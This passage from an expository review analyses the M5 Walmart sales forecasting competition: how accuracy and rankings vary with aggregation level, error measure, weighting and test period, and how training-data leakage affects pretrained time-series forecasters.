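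| 12 (product and store) | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.875 | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.875 (6th) |
| All levels | 0.671 | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.520 (1st) |

In's error was 53% lower than ES_bu's at level 1, 21% lower at level 9 and 3% lower at level 12. Each level counts for a twelfth of the score. Levels 1 to 9 accounted for 94% of his overall lead over ES_bu, and level 12 accounted for 2%.

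The other leading teams showed a similar pattern across levels. On average, the top 50 teams improved on ES_bu by 40% at level 1, about 23% at levels 5 to 7 and 3% at levels 10 to 12. Their scores range from 0.162 to 0.359 at level 1 but only from 0.875 to 0.912 at level 12.

A good overall rank is a poor guide to accuracy on single products. Anderer had the best scores at levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 but did worse than ES_bu at level 10 and ranked 48th of the 50 at level 12. The team that came 48th overall had the worst company-level score of the 50 but the sixth-best score at level 12. YeonJun In, who won the competition, ranked 11th at level 12.

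No team led at every level, so the organisers calculated what a mixture could have achieved. Taking the best team's score at each level would have given 0.508, but nobody could have known in advance which team to use for which level, and the lower-level forecasts would not have summed to the higher-level ones. A plain average of the forecasts from the five teams that led at least one level scored 0.510, did sum correctly across levels, and matched the best entries at level 12 with 0.876. The organisers also picked these five teams after seeing the results.

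### Ordering single products for single stores

A store manager who orders single products needs the level 12 forecasts. At that level, In's winning method had an error of 0.884, which was 3% lower than ES_bu's (0.915) and 6% lower than a simple moving average's (0.938). If the manager keeps spare stock in proportion to the typical forecast error, a 3% lower error means 29 spare units instead of 30. Someone who plans staff or deliveries for a whole department in a store would gain much more, since In's error at level 9 was 21% lower than ES_bu's.

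Kolassa found that In's forecasts had a lower mean squared error than ES_bu on only 58.5% of the series. ES_bu beat all five winning entries on 19.3% of the series. Nearly all of the series are at the three most detailed levels.

Anderer's entry beat ES_bu on only 6.7% of the series, which Kolassa attributes to its forecasts all being whole numbers. If a product's sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.4 units a day, rounding the forecast to 0 raises the mean squared error from 0.40 to 0.56 and the RMSE by 18%. The dollar weights hide much of this error because products that sell so rarely usually bring in little money, but a store manager who has to keep thousands of them in stock would notice it.

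A better forecast may not change how much a store orders. In Kolassa's example, a store sells 3 units of a product in a week, so a forecast of 4 is better than a forecast of 6. But if the product comes in packs of 8 and the shelf is empty, the store orders one pack either way. At a European retailer he worked with, only 18% of 929 products came in single units, and the most common pack size was 12. He adds that accuracy matters during promotions, when stores order far more than one pack.

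### Were the small gains due to noise or to the scoring?

The organisers attribute the small gains at the lower levels to uncertainty, because sales of one product in one store are volatile and their trends and seasonal patterns are hard to pick out. The example product's sales have a variance of 2.29, and this chance variation adds to every forecaster's mean squared error. If In's forecast were exactly the true mean of 0.9 units, ES_bu's forecast would have to miss the mean by 0.4 units, or 45%, to score 3.5% worse, as it did at level 12. A gap of 3% in the score can therefore hide a large difference in how well two methods estimate average demand.

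The organisers also noticed larger errors at weekends, especially at the lowest levels, and concluded that even the best entries had missed part of the weekly pattern. But forecasts that got mean sales exactly right would probably also have larger errors at weekends, because people buy more then. If sales follow a Poisson distribution and their mean is 40% higher at weekends, the RMSE of such a forecast is 18% higher.

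The alternative explanation is that entrants worked on whatever improved their score most. Level 12 counted for only a twelfth of the score, and Anderer and Li write that they accepted worse forecasts for single products to gain accuracy at higher levels of aggregation. The organisers conclude that the winners concentrated on expensive and fast-selling products. When they ranked the top 50 entrants by average position over all series, the winner, In, came only 13th.

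For *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (2022), Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues asked 73 forecasting researchers why machine learning had won the M5. Only 17 replied, and "dataset" was the most common word in their answers. The paper raises the possibility that the top methods were merely those that best fitted the contest's data, error measure and benchmarks.

Tuning can explain Anderer's low rank at level 12, but not why nobody in the top 50 did much better there. Miyahara, In, and Jeon and Seong all trained their models on single products with a loss that ignores the sums, and they beat ES_bu by only 3% to 4% at that level. Ma and Fildes trained a single recursive model on all product-store series without adjusting it to any higher level. It scored 0.867 at level 12, no better than the 0.866 they calculated for In's average. Ignoring the upper levels therefore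 brought no visible benefit with the boosted trees of 2020.

However, the top 50 teams are ranked by overall score, so the list could omit a team that specialised in single products. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes one such team's entry in the M5's parallel contest on forecast distributions, which came sixth of 909 overall but first at level 12. It used state-space models, the statistical family that includes exponential smoothing.

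The organisers also became more cautious. Their 2020 report listed the superiority of simple machine learning methods as its first finding. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) compares the results with ten predictions the organisers wrote down before the contest. In it, they still see great potential in machine learning and in training on many series together, but add that simple statistical methods fitted to one series at a time "may still be competitive" on highly detailed data.

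## How the ranking changes with the measure and the weights

The M5 organisers ranked the entries by WRMSSE. When they and other researchers scored the same forecasts in other ways, the order of the leading teams changed almost completely, but most of the top entries still beat the best benchmark.

### Ranking the teams on every series

Makridakis and colleagues rescored the top 50 entries and ES_bu, the best benchmark, with a procedure called multiple comparisons with the best. They ranked the 51 methods by RMSSE on each of the 42,840 series, with 1 for the lowest error, and averaged each method's ranks. The procedure puts an interval around each average, and two methods differ significantly if their intervals do not overlap.

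Average ranks and weighted errors can produce different winners. Suppose a company sells nine products, and a contest gives half the weight to total sales and half to the products. Team A has an error of 0.20 on the total and 0.90 on every product, while team B has 0.30 and 0.89. Team A wins on the weighted error, with 0.55 against 0.595. But team B is better on all nine products, so its average rank across the ten series is 1.1 against 1.9 for team A.

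Something similar happened in the M5:

| Team | Place by WRMSSE | Place by average rank | Error at level 1 (company) | Error at level 12 (product and store) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 1 | 13 | 0.199 | 0.884 |
| Anderer | 2 | 47 | 0.186 | 0.907 |
| Jeon and Seong | 3 | 6 | 0.236 | 0.875 |
| Miyahara | 4 | 17 | 0.254 | 0.886 |
| Lahoud | 5 | 29 | 0.213 | 0.897 |
| wyzJack | 6 | 4 | 0.248 | 0.875 |
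| SHJ | 8 | 1 | 0.279 | 0.878 |
| golubyatniks | 48 | 5 | 0.359 | 0.879 |

Team SHJ had larger errors than In at each of the nine upper levels and slightly smaller errors at levels 10 to 12. Those three levels contain 99.6% of the series, so they almost entirely determine the average rank. Anderer ranked 47th of the 50 because his whole-number forecasts did badly on slow-selling products.

Over all 50 entries, the two orders are almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). The correlation would surely be higher over all 5,507 teams, because the top 50 have similar WRMSSE scores (0.520 to 0.576) and small differences decide their order.

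The benchmark ES_bu also did better on average rank than on WRMSSE. All 50 entries beat it by at least 14% on WRMSSE, but nine had a worse average rank. Those nine had also beaten it at level 12, when the organisers weighted products by dollar sales. They probably forecast high-revenue products more accurately than ES_bu did, and many of the others less accurately.

Average ranks ignore the size of the errors, so a team gains as much from beating a rival by 0.001 as by 0.5. They also depend on who else takes part. For example, the entries in 22nd and 23rd place have identical scores at all twelve levels, so their forecasts are probably nearly the same. A team that beats one of them on a series usually beats both and gains two places.

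The 51 average ranks lie roughly between 22 and 30, and chance alone would put every method at 26. Even SHJ was therefore in the middle of the field on a typical series. The test can still separate the teams because it covers 42,840 series. With that many series and 51 methods, the usual formula gives an interval of about 0.2 places on each side. When Chin and colleagues ran a similar test on only 31 groups of spare parts, two methods had to differ by 10.9 places for the test to separate them, which was more than the gap in average rank between the first and twentieth methods.

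The formula assumes that the series are independent, but every sale in the M5 appears in twelve of them. Islam and Mohammed (2026) checked the effect of such dependence in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, using data from their employer, an online marketplace for technical repair work. They had scored each customer up to eight times. When they kept only one score per customer, the difference needed for significance rose from 0.37 to 0.92 places, but the order of the methods hardly changed. The M5's intervals are probably too narrow as well, though a gap of several places, like the one between SHJ and Anderer, would most likely remain significant.

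In the M4, the five most accurate entries were also the top five by average rank. The M4 weighted all series equally and included no aggregated series, so a team could not win by doing very well on a few important ones. However, according to *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022), Egrioglu and Fildes objected that the M4's measure averages skewed errors, and preferred medians. They also saw little value in a combined ranking, because different methods were best on different subsets of the data.

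### Splitting the products in half

A ranking is of little use to a retailer if it would change with other products from the same shops. Hewamalage and colleagues used the 76 random splits described earlier to measure how much rankings change. They define a measure's rank stability as the average correlation between the rankings on the two halves of each split.

The results below are for the top five and top 50 entries. Except for MAE, the columns without dollar weights show average scores that count all twelve levels equally.

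| Measure | Top 5 | Top 50 | Top 5, dollar weights | Top 50, dollar weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| MASE | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| RMSSE | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.29 (the M5's measure) | 0.56 (the M5's measure) |
| sMAPE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| WAPE | 0.83 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |

With five teams, a correlation of 0.8 means that two pairs of neighbours have swapped places. A correlation of 0.3, close to the M5's 0.29, means a much larger change. For example, the winner could fall to fourth, the third-placed team rise to first and the fourth-placed team rise to third.

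Dollar weights lower the stability of every measure in the table except MAE over the top 50. MASE and RMSSE are also less stable than sMAPE and WAPE, which divide by sales in the test period instead of by past changes in sales. One unusual day years ago can distort a scale based on the past, as in the example of the customer who bought 500 units. Hewamalage and colleagues caution that this difference between the two pairs of measures may be specific to the M5 data.

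With all 42,840 series pooled and weighted equally, the stability of all four scale-free measures (MASE, RMSSE, sMAPE and WAPE) rose to 1.00 for the top five and to 0.98 or 0.99 for the top 50. An average over thousands of individual products changes little from one half to the other.

Stability also varies with the level:

| Level | RMSSE | RMSSE with dollar weights | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (company) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
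| 3 (store) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 5 (department) | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 9 (store and department) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 12 (product and store) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| All levels | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The ranking is generally less stable with fewer series, though stability falls unevenly. Hewamalage and colleagues also added up all sales over all 28 days, so that each team had a single total to forecast. Stability was then 0.66 for nearly every measure. MAE, MASE, RMSSE and WAPE all rank the teams by how far their forecasts are from that total. sMAPE differed slightly because it also divides by the forecast.

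With dollar weights, the combined score is less stable than the score at any single level. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute this to rankings that differ between levels, since teams that do well on the company total tend to do worse on single products. If team A leads at the top level and team B at the bottom, their combined scores may be nearly equal, so a small change at either level can swap their ranks. In an experiment that scored only levels 1 and 12, stability fell as the weight of level 1 increased, then rose again once level 1 dominated.

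These figures are rough estimates of how far to trust the M5 ranking. Each half has only half the products, so the full ranking is probably more stable than they suggest. But both halves cover the same 28 days in the same shops, so a team whose forecasts happened to suit that month benefits in both. The ranking did not carry over from the first 14 days of the test period to the last 14.

In *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) drew five samples of 18 annual series and five of about 20 quarterly series from the M1. They used six error measures to rank 11 methods on each annual sample and 13 on each quarterly one. The average correlation between the rankings a measure gave on different samples was 0.20 for RMSE, 0.50 for MAPE and 0.70 for "Percent Better", the share of forecasts that beat the naive method. Armstrong and Collopy calculated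 that RMSE would need 170 series to be as reliable as Percent Better was with 18.

RMSE did so badly because it does not adjust for scale. Armstrong and Collopy cite the statistician Chris Chatfield's finding that five of the M1's 1,001 series determined its RMSE ranking. Another researcher had used that ranking to claim that a Bayesian method was the most accurate.

### The formula, the weights and the level

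Hewamalage and colleagues also ranked the 50 best entries on the full M5 data with each measure and correlated the results with the WRMSSE ranking:

| Measure | Correlation with the WRMSSE ranking |
|---|---|
| MASE with dollar weights | 0.93 |
| MAE | 0.79 |
| RMSSE | 0.73 |
| MASE | 0.70 |
| sMAPE with dollar weights | 0.56 |
| WAPE | 0.54 |
| MAE with dollar weights | 0.50 |
| sMAPE | 0.49 |

Replacing squared errors with absolute errors while keeping the dollar weights hardly changes the ranking (0.93). Dropping the weights while keeping squared errors changes it more (0.73). Plain MAE gives a ranking fairly close to WRMSSE's, probably because it measures errors in units, so the series with the highest sales have the most influence, as they do with dollar weights.

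MAE with dollar weights agrees much less, although it seems closely related. MAE does not scale errors, and errors on the company's total sales are far larger in units than errors on single products, so the few series at the top levels dominate the score. The resulting ranking is almost unrelated to the sMAPE ranking, with a correlation of 0.01. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that such correlations are less reliable when a measure is less stable, so small differences between the figures in the table mean little.

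Islam and Mohammed found a similar pattern with simpler methods. They summed the M5 data by month and compared seven methods, including a baseline that takes sales in the same month of the previous year and adjusts them for the recent trend. The baseline came first for the company total, the three states and the ten stores. It came fourth for categories and departments within stores, and last for single products in single stores. Ranking the methods by MASE instead of RMSSE did not change their order.

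On their employer's data, the same kind of baseline ranked second of 19 methods for the marketplace's total value and 17th for single customers. To see where the fall happened, they divided the 5,779 customers into groups by size and forecast each group's total:

| Number of groups | Average customers per group | Baseline's place by average rank (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 12 |
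| 25 | 231 | 14 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 |
| 625 | 9 | 17 |

Most of the fall came with the first split, when each group still had more than a thousand customers. (The baseline is fifth rather than second on the total here because this table uses average ranks instead of the average percentage error.)

Weights mattered less on these data. When Islam and Mohammed weighted each customer by the value of its orders, the baseline rose only from 23rd to 20th of 25 methods. But they also found that two methods, one of them LightGBM, beat the baseline on average RMSSE per customer and lost to it significantly on the pooled absolute errors of all customers. Pooling lets the largest customers' errors dominate the result, much as weighting would.

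The choice between squared and absolute errors had the least influence in both studies, even though it determines the best forecast for an intermittent product. The likely reason is that the M5 teams knew the measure and aimed for average sales. None of the top 50 could have forecast zero for every product and still done well on the company total. If the organisers had announced MASE on single products instead, teams would have trained their models on absolute errors and submitted different forecasts. Rescoring old entries does not capture this, so it understates the effect of choosing squared or absolute errors.

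### Multiplying every forecast by a constant

In one experiment, Hewamalage and colleagues let each entry adapt slightly by multiplying all of the team's forecasts by a constant. For each team, they tried 500 values between 0 and 2 and kept the one with the lowest error on the test period. They then compared the adjusted ranking with the original. No forecaster could make this adjustment in practice, because it requires knowing the actual sales.

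The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 at the bottom level and 0.62 at the company level for WRMSSE, and 0.91 and 0.55 for MAE. A single constant can correct one total that is too high or too low, but not thousands of separate product forecasts.

The store in the earlier example sells 1,000 units on every weekday and 1,400 on every weekend day. Team A forecasts 950 and 1,330, which has the right weekly pattern but is 5% too low throughout. Team B forecasts 1,030 and 1,330 and wins with an RMSE of 45 against 56. If each team multiplies its forecasts by the constant that minimizes its RMSE, team A's error falls to zero and team B's stays at 45. The original ranking therefore depended on which team came closer to the average level of sales, and in the M5 that level could shift from one month to the next. Anderer and Lahoud each tried to match that level by adjusting their forecasts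 up or down overall, without knowing actual sales.

Under sMAPE at the bottom level, the experiment produced no ranking, because the best constant for every method was zero. This happened because sMAPE gives any positive forecast an error of 200% on a day without sales. (Hewamalage and colleagues must have counted a zero forecast on such a day as perfect, since dropping those days would have given zero the worst possible score.) MAE did not make zero the best constant for every method, probably because products that sell many units every day dominate an average of unscaled errors.

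### A stable measure can be the wrong one

At the bottom level of the M5, sMAPE has a stability of 1.00, the highest of any measure. A retailer who used it to compare forecasts would get almost the same ranking from any half of the products. But a forecast of zero sales for every product would score better on sMAPE than any of those forecasts.

Measures based on absolute or percentage errors have a further problem when forecasts must add up, because the best forecasts for individual products may not sum to the best forecast for their total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* illustrates this with two products whose sales are independent and follow the same skewed distribution, with a mean of 2 units. The table compares the best forecasts for each product and for their total.

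| Measure | Best forecast for each product | Sum of the two forecasts | Best forecast for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| MAE | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 |
| MAPE | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 |

The best product forecasts add up to the best forecast for the total only under squared errors, because means add up and medians generally do not. Under MAPE, the best forecast for the total is almost twice the sum of the best product forecasts. The gap depends on how the products' sales are related. The best forecast for the total under MAPE is 1.67 if their sales tend to rise and fall together, and 3.56 if one tends to rise when the other falls.

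Intermittent sales make the problem much worse. Suppose a company sells the example product in 10,000 shops, and sales in each shop are independent. Zero is the best forecast for each shop under MAE, MASE or WAPE, but the company sells about 9,000 units a day. Because the M5 organisers calculated totals by adding up the teams' product forecasts, a team scored by MASE or WAPE would have had to accept worse scores for either its products or its totals. The ranking would then have partly depended on which one each team chose.

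WRMSSE avoids this problem but is less stable. It rewards forecasts close to average sales at every level, as the organisers intended, yet its ranking of the top five teams would probably have been different with another selection of Walmart's products. Changing the measure and changing the weights solve different problems. The pooled version of RMSSE keeps squared errors and is almost perfectly stable, but it gives the company total almost no influence.

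### Where different measures agree

Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that fine distinctions in the M5 ranking are unreliable, but that broad findings, such as the effectiveness of decision trees, are likely to hold. They did not test this directly, but the average ranks partly support it, because 41 of the top 50 entries stayed ahead of ES_bu under a scoring method that none of them had aimed for. Of the 17 top-50 teams that described their methods, almost all had used LightGBM in similar ways. Much of the reshuffling within the top 50 is therefore probably similar models swapping places, which matters to the prizewinners but not to a retailer choosing a type of method.

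Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), in *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, compared the average ranks of methods under the measures most common in research and business. In their large empirical study, the ranks differed only slightly between measures, and agreed most closely within each group of measures (percentage, relative or scaled).

Part of that agreement follows from arithmetic. MASE and WAPE divide MAE by a number that is the same for every method on a given series, so all three measures rank the methods identically on that series. RMSE and RMSSE also give the same ranking as each other. Ranking by series removes the influence of scales and weights, which caused much of the disagreement in the M5. The study shows that common formulas often agree on individual series, but not whether they agree when a contest adds up errors with very unequal weights.

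Different ways of combining scores can also produce similar rankings. *Learning to forecast* (2022) compares three methods of combining scores from 15 categories (three quantities at five horizons) in a forecasting challenge run as part of a course. The organisers added up each participant's ranks. The alternatives were to add up the raw scores or skill scores, which put the categories on a common scale. The correlation between any two of the resulting rankings was at least 0.984, although the runner-up would have won on raw scores. There were only 15 categories, and none outweighed the others as the company total did in the M5.

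Adding more series reduces the influence of chance on the rankings, but it doesn't make measures agree if they favor different forecasts. In Armstrong and Collopy's annual data from the M1, the average correlation between rankings by different measures rose, as they expected, from 0.34 with 18 series to 0.68 with 90. They took this as evidence that all six measures assess the same thing. The M5 had 42,840 series, yet its WRMSSE ranking had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the rankings by sMAPE and WAPE. The M1's series were positive and mostly smooth, so the mean and the median were probably close together, and a good forecast by one measure was usually good by the others. The mean and the median are far apart for a product with no sales on most days.

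## Test periods, horizons and whether results carry over

The M5 organisers scored every entry on the same 28 days, from 23 May to 19 June 2016. Models that did well in those weeks often did badly in the previous four, so a different test period could have produced a different winner.

### One forecast origin or several

The forecast origin is the last day whose data the forecaster may use. A single-origin test uses one origin and one test period after it, while a rolling-origin test repeats the forecast from several origins. With a 28-day horizon, a forecaster might use data up to 27 March, then up to 24 April, then up to 22 May, and average the three scores. At each step, the forecaster either keeps all older data (an expanding window) or drops the oldest days to keep the training data the same length (a rolling window).

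Competitions favour a single forecast origin because it lets them keep the test data secret. But in their guide for data scientists, Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the resulting errors may reflect patterns specific to that one period, and may be of little use for judging accuracy at Christmas or other holidays.

The M5's test period covered 28 days, about a thirteenth of a year. Makridakis and colleagues write that they picked it at random from about six years of Walmart data, on the conditions that entrants had more than five years of training data and that the last 56 days included at least two special events. The test period included Memorial Day, the basketball finals and part of Ramadan, but not Thanksgiving or Christmas.

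Some later studies use several forecast origins on the same data. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* tests methods on four 28-day windows between November 2015 and February 2016, and excludes the following 84 days from every run.

### The leaderboard and the blind test

The M5 ran in two phases. From 3 March to 31 May 2020, teams could submit up to five sets of forecasts a day for the four weeks from 25 April to 22 May 2016, and a public leaderboard showed their scores. On 1 June the organisers released the actual sales for those weeks. Teams then had until 30 June to forecast the following 28 days, without any feedback. If a team didn't choose a final set, the system picked the one with the best score in the first phase.

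Teams that choose models by leaderboard score tend to pick those that happened to suit the month it covers. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good models that would score 0.60 in the long run, and chance moves each score by about 0.03 in any one month. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 0.54 on the leaderboard and 0.60 the next month. In the M5, a team could make up to 450 attempts during the first phase.

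In total, 415 teams beat ES_bu, but 672 would have done so if each team's best submission had counted. The organisers suspect that misleading validation scores led the other 257 teams to choose the wrong submission.

The top four teams guarded against chance results by testing their models on several past 28-day windows. Anderer and In each used the last four, Miyahara five, and Jeon and Seong fourteen. In the example above, averaging over four independent months would halve the effect of chance, so the best of the 20 models would appear to score about 0.57 instead of 0.54.

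Ma and Fildes reran the winner's code on the four windows before the test period, so their results show what a forecaster would have chosen using each kind of validation. The table shows WRMSSE over all twelve levels.

| In's models | Average of four past windows | Leaderboard window only | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, by store | 0.606 | 0.474 | 0.667 |
| Recursive, by store and category | 0.588 | 0.513 | 0.579 |
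| Recursive, by store and department | 0.584 | 0.569 | 0.548 |
| Direct, by store | 0.698 | 0.773 | 0.525 |
| Direct, by store and category | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.547 |
| Direct, by store and department | 0.770 | 0.852 | 0.599 |
| Average of the six forecasts | 0.600 | 0.634 | 0.518 |

Neither the leaderboard nor the average of four windows would have led an entrant to pick the winning combination. An entrant choosing by the leaderboard alone would have picked the recursive model by store and scored 0.667, barely better than ES_bu's 0.671. One choosing by the four-window average would have picked the recursive model by store and department, whose score of 0.548 would have come about tenth.

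In's reason for combining recursive and direct models was that the recursive ones were better on average but less stable. In this rerun, the direct models were no steadier over the four windows and clearly worse on average. From 28 March to 24 April, however, the direct model by store scored 0.553, ahead of all three recursive models (0.564 to 0.645), and the average of the six forecasts scored 0.518, better than any single model. Past data therefore offered some support for including the direct models, but in the other three windows the average of the six was worse than the best recursive model.

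### The same models in other months

Ma and Fildes also tested three boosted-tree models of their own on all five windows. Two are the recursive and direct models described earlier, each trained on all product-store series. The third forecasts sales for each of the 70 store-department combinations, then splits each forecast among the products by their share of sales in the previous four weeks.

| Window (2016) | Recursive | Direct | Store-department |
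|---|---|---|---|
| 1–28 February | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| 29 February–27 March | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 |
| 28 March–24 April | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 |
| 25 April–22 May (leaderboard) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 |
| 23 May–19 June (test) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.563 |

The direct model would have beaten the M5 winner in the test period. The store-department model had the best average and won three of the five windows, but its test score would have placed it about 34th. Miyahara's team, which came fourth with a similar direct approach, scored between 0.509 and 0.656 in the four earlier windows and was surprised by its final rank. Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery".

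The instability comes from the upper levels. For the company total, the recursive model's error rose from 0.213 in the leaderboard window to 0.537 in the test period, while the direct model's fell from 0.565 to 0.188. Ma and Fildes trace this to the correlation between errors on different products, which changes from month to month and determines how far those errors cancel out in the total.

At the bottom level, the recursive model had the lowest error of the three in all five windows. It also beat a regression fitted separately to each series by 9% to 11% each time. That margin overstates the recursive model's advantage, because the regression did not use past sales as an input and did worse than ES_bu in the test period (0.953 against 0.915). Still, the case for training one model on many products does not depend on a single favorable month, because the advantage held in every window.

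Ma and Fildes recommend that future competitions use several rolling test periods. This would reward models like their store-department model, which was never the worst of the three.

### Accuracy by horizon

Makridakis and colleagues scored the 50 best entries separately for each of the 28 days. At the higher aggregation levels, errors stayed roughly constant as the horizon grew, and sometimes fell slightly. At levels 10 to 12, where the series are single products, errors clearly grew with the horizon. The organisers explain that trends and seasonal patterns dominate total sales and remain useful four weeks ahead, while sales of single products are too irregular for that.

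With one origin, however, each distance corresponds to a single date. The one-day-ahead forecast is always for Monday 23 May, and the 28-day-ahead forecast is always for Sunday 19 June. The errors would grow in the same way if sales of single products were harder to predict in mid-June. A rolling-origin test can separate the effect of distance from the effect of the date by forecasting the same date from different distances.

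Ma and Fildes's recursive model beat the direct one at the bottom level in all five windows, with a horizon of 28 days. This suggests that the length of the horizon matters less for recursive models than one might expect. Critics have long argued that these models accumulate errors over long horizons because each forecast builds on the one before.

### The first and second half of the test period

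Hewamalage and colleagues split the M5's test period into two halves of 14 days and ranked the 50 best entries on each. The correlation between the two rankings was -0.14 under WRMSSE and between -0.20 and 0.10 under the eight other measures they tried.

| Level | Correlation between the two halves (WRMSSE) |
|---|---|
| 1 (company) | 0.24 |
| 4 (category) | 0.00 |
| 5 (department) | -0.13 |
| 9 (store and department) | 0.39 |
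| 10 (product) | 0.77 |
| 12 (product and store) | 0.74 |
| All levels | -0.14 |

The overall correlation is too small to support Hewamalage and colleagues' interpretation that the better a method did in the first half, the worse it did in the second. With 50 unrelated entries, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.14, positive or negative.

Using only the top 50 teams also lowers the correlation. They were the best over the full 28 days, so a team with a poor first half could be among them only if its second half was good. Across all 5,507 teams, the correlation would probably be positive. The bottom level is less affected because it had little influence on which teams reached the top 50.

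The authors note that the two halves differ in horizon as well as date. The first covers forecasts for 1 to 14 days ahead and the second 15 to 28 days, and some entries may be better at short range. But horizon had little effect on errors at the upper levels, where the rankings were least stable. Ma and Fildes's windows all have the same 28-day horizon, and their models still changed rank. The date is therefore the more likely cause of the changes in ranking.

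Hewamalage and colleagues suggest averaging over a longer test period to get stable rankings, though they did not test this.

### Do the results hold for other retailers?

A ranking from the M5 might apply only to Walmart, even if it held in every month. Theodorou and colleagues compared the M5's product-store series with 174,654 series from 54 stores of Corporación Favorita and 7,248 series from a Greek supermarket chain with 227 stores. The Greek data run from April 2018 to May 2020 and include the first Covid-19 lockdown.

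One study compared the M5 series with series from two other retailers, Favorita and a Greek retailer. It described each series by 42 statistics, such as the share of days without sales, and used an algorithm to place the series on a two-dimensional map, with similar series close together. It then divided the map into 900 squares and looked for squares that contained series from another retailer but none from the M5. Only 2.48% of the Favorita series and 0.37% of the Greek ones fell in such squares. The study concludes that the M5's findings can be relevant to various retailers.

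Three of the six authors organised the M5. The test is lenient because a square counts as covered if it contains even one M5 series, and there are 34 M5 series for every square on the map. The authors also kept only statistics that distinguish Walmart's own states, stores and product groups from one another, and these may not be the ones that distinguish Walmart from other retailers.

The test also ignores how common each kind of series is, which can change the ranking even when two datasets contain the same kinds, as the M5 and Favorita do. In the M5, 73% of series are intermittent but not lumpy, compared with 25% at Favorita. Suppose method A has an error of 0.90 on these series and 1.00 on all others, while method B has 0.95 on everything. Method A then has a lower average error than method B on the M5 (0.927 against 0.95) but a higher one on Favorita (0.975 against 0.95).

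Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at sales, not prices or promotions, and only at physical shops that mostly sell groceries. Their results may not apply to online retailers or to sellers of electronics or medicines.

Running the same methods on several retailers' data tests more directly whether results carry over. Before the M5, its organisers had tried most of their benchmarks on daily sales of a large Greek retailer, where some machine learning methods beat Croston's method, especially when trained on many series together. That result did not carry over to the M5, where both machine learning benchmarks trained this way did worse overall than Croston's method. LightGBM's success has carried over better, as it was also the basis of the winning entries in earlier Kaggle contests on Favorita's sales and on restaurant visits.

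### When the model has already seen the test data

Developers train pretrained forecasters once on large collections of series and then apply them to new ones. Anyone can now download the M5's test data, so those collections can include it. *AME-TS* does not compare its model directly with other pretrained forecasters on the M5, because many of them had the M5 in their training data.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. In the direct kind, the test series themselves were in the training data. They looked for 401 datasets in the papers on 22 pretrained forecasters and found that only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of these models. Overlaps are hard to spot because repositories rename, rescale and shorten the same data. One Australian electricity dataset also circulates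 under another name at a thousandth of its original scale.

Training a model on other series from the test period leaks information indirectly. For example, another American grocer's sales for June 2016 contain some information about Walmart's sales that month. The M3 and M4 already had a version of this problem, because their series covered different dates and the training data of one could reveal events in the test period of another.

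To measure the effect, Meyer and colleagues trained a small neural network on seven stock indices and some unrelated series, then used it to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Up to 1 May, during the Covid-19 crash, the average error was 190 points when the training data for the other indices ran through 2020, and 217 points when those data ended in December 2019. The errors did not differ for the rest of the year.

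Direct leakage can have a larger effect. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment that compared two versions of the pretrained forecaster Moirai, one of which was trained on part of the test data. That version's average percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones. The difference was much greater for large models than for small ones. The two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

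Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect. They used daily rainfall records, which resemble intermittent demand because 73% of days are dry. They confirmed, value by value, that 299 test windows were in the training data of the forecaster Chronos, and compared its accuracy on these with its accuracy on windows from nearby gauges that were not in the training data. The model did slightly worse on the gauges in its training data. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimate that having a gauge in the training data could have improved the model's training loss by at most 5% to 6%.

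In a second experiment, they added copies of series to the training data of six models and counted how many times a model had to train on a copy before its forecasts of that series noticeably improved. Most needed 8 to 80 exposures, and a small version of Moirai showed no effect after 320. They estimate that Chronos originally trained on each day of the rainfall records only about once. Other models train on their data several times, so the result for Chronos may not apply to them. A gain of a few per cent would also matter in the M5, where the winner beat ES_bu by only 3% on single products.

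The error measure can also hide leakage. On the rainfall data, one version of Chronos had a MASE of 0.6398, exactly the same as a forecast of zero for every day, because the median of its predictions was almost always zero. Much larger versions got identical scores on most windows, so MASE could not have shown whether any of them had memorized the data.

### What a clean test needs

Meyer and colleagues argue that nobody can police what developers train on, so the organisers of a test have to guarantee that its data are new. Under their conditions, developers may train on any data, but the whole test period must come after the latest training data used by any model compared. New series from an old period are only a partial solution, because they still allow indirect leakage.

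The second condition is hard to check. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most of the models it tests have no published training cutoff date. Organisers can use a model's release date instead. *TSFMAudit* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a particular dataset was in a model's training data, and tries it on six models and 137 datasets.

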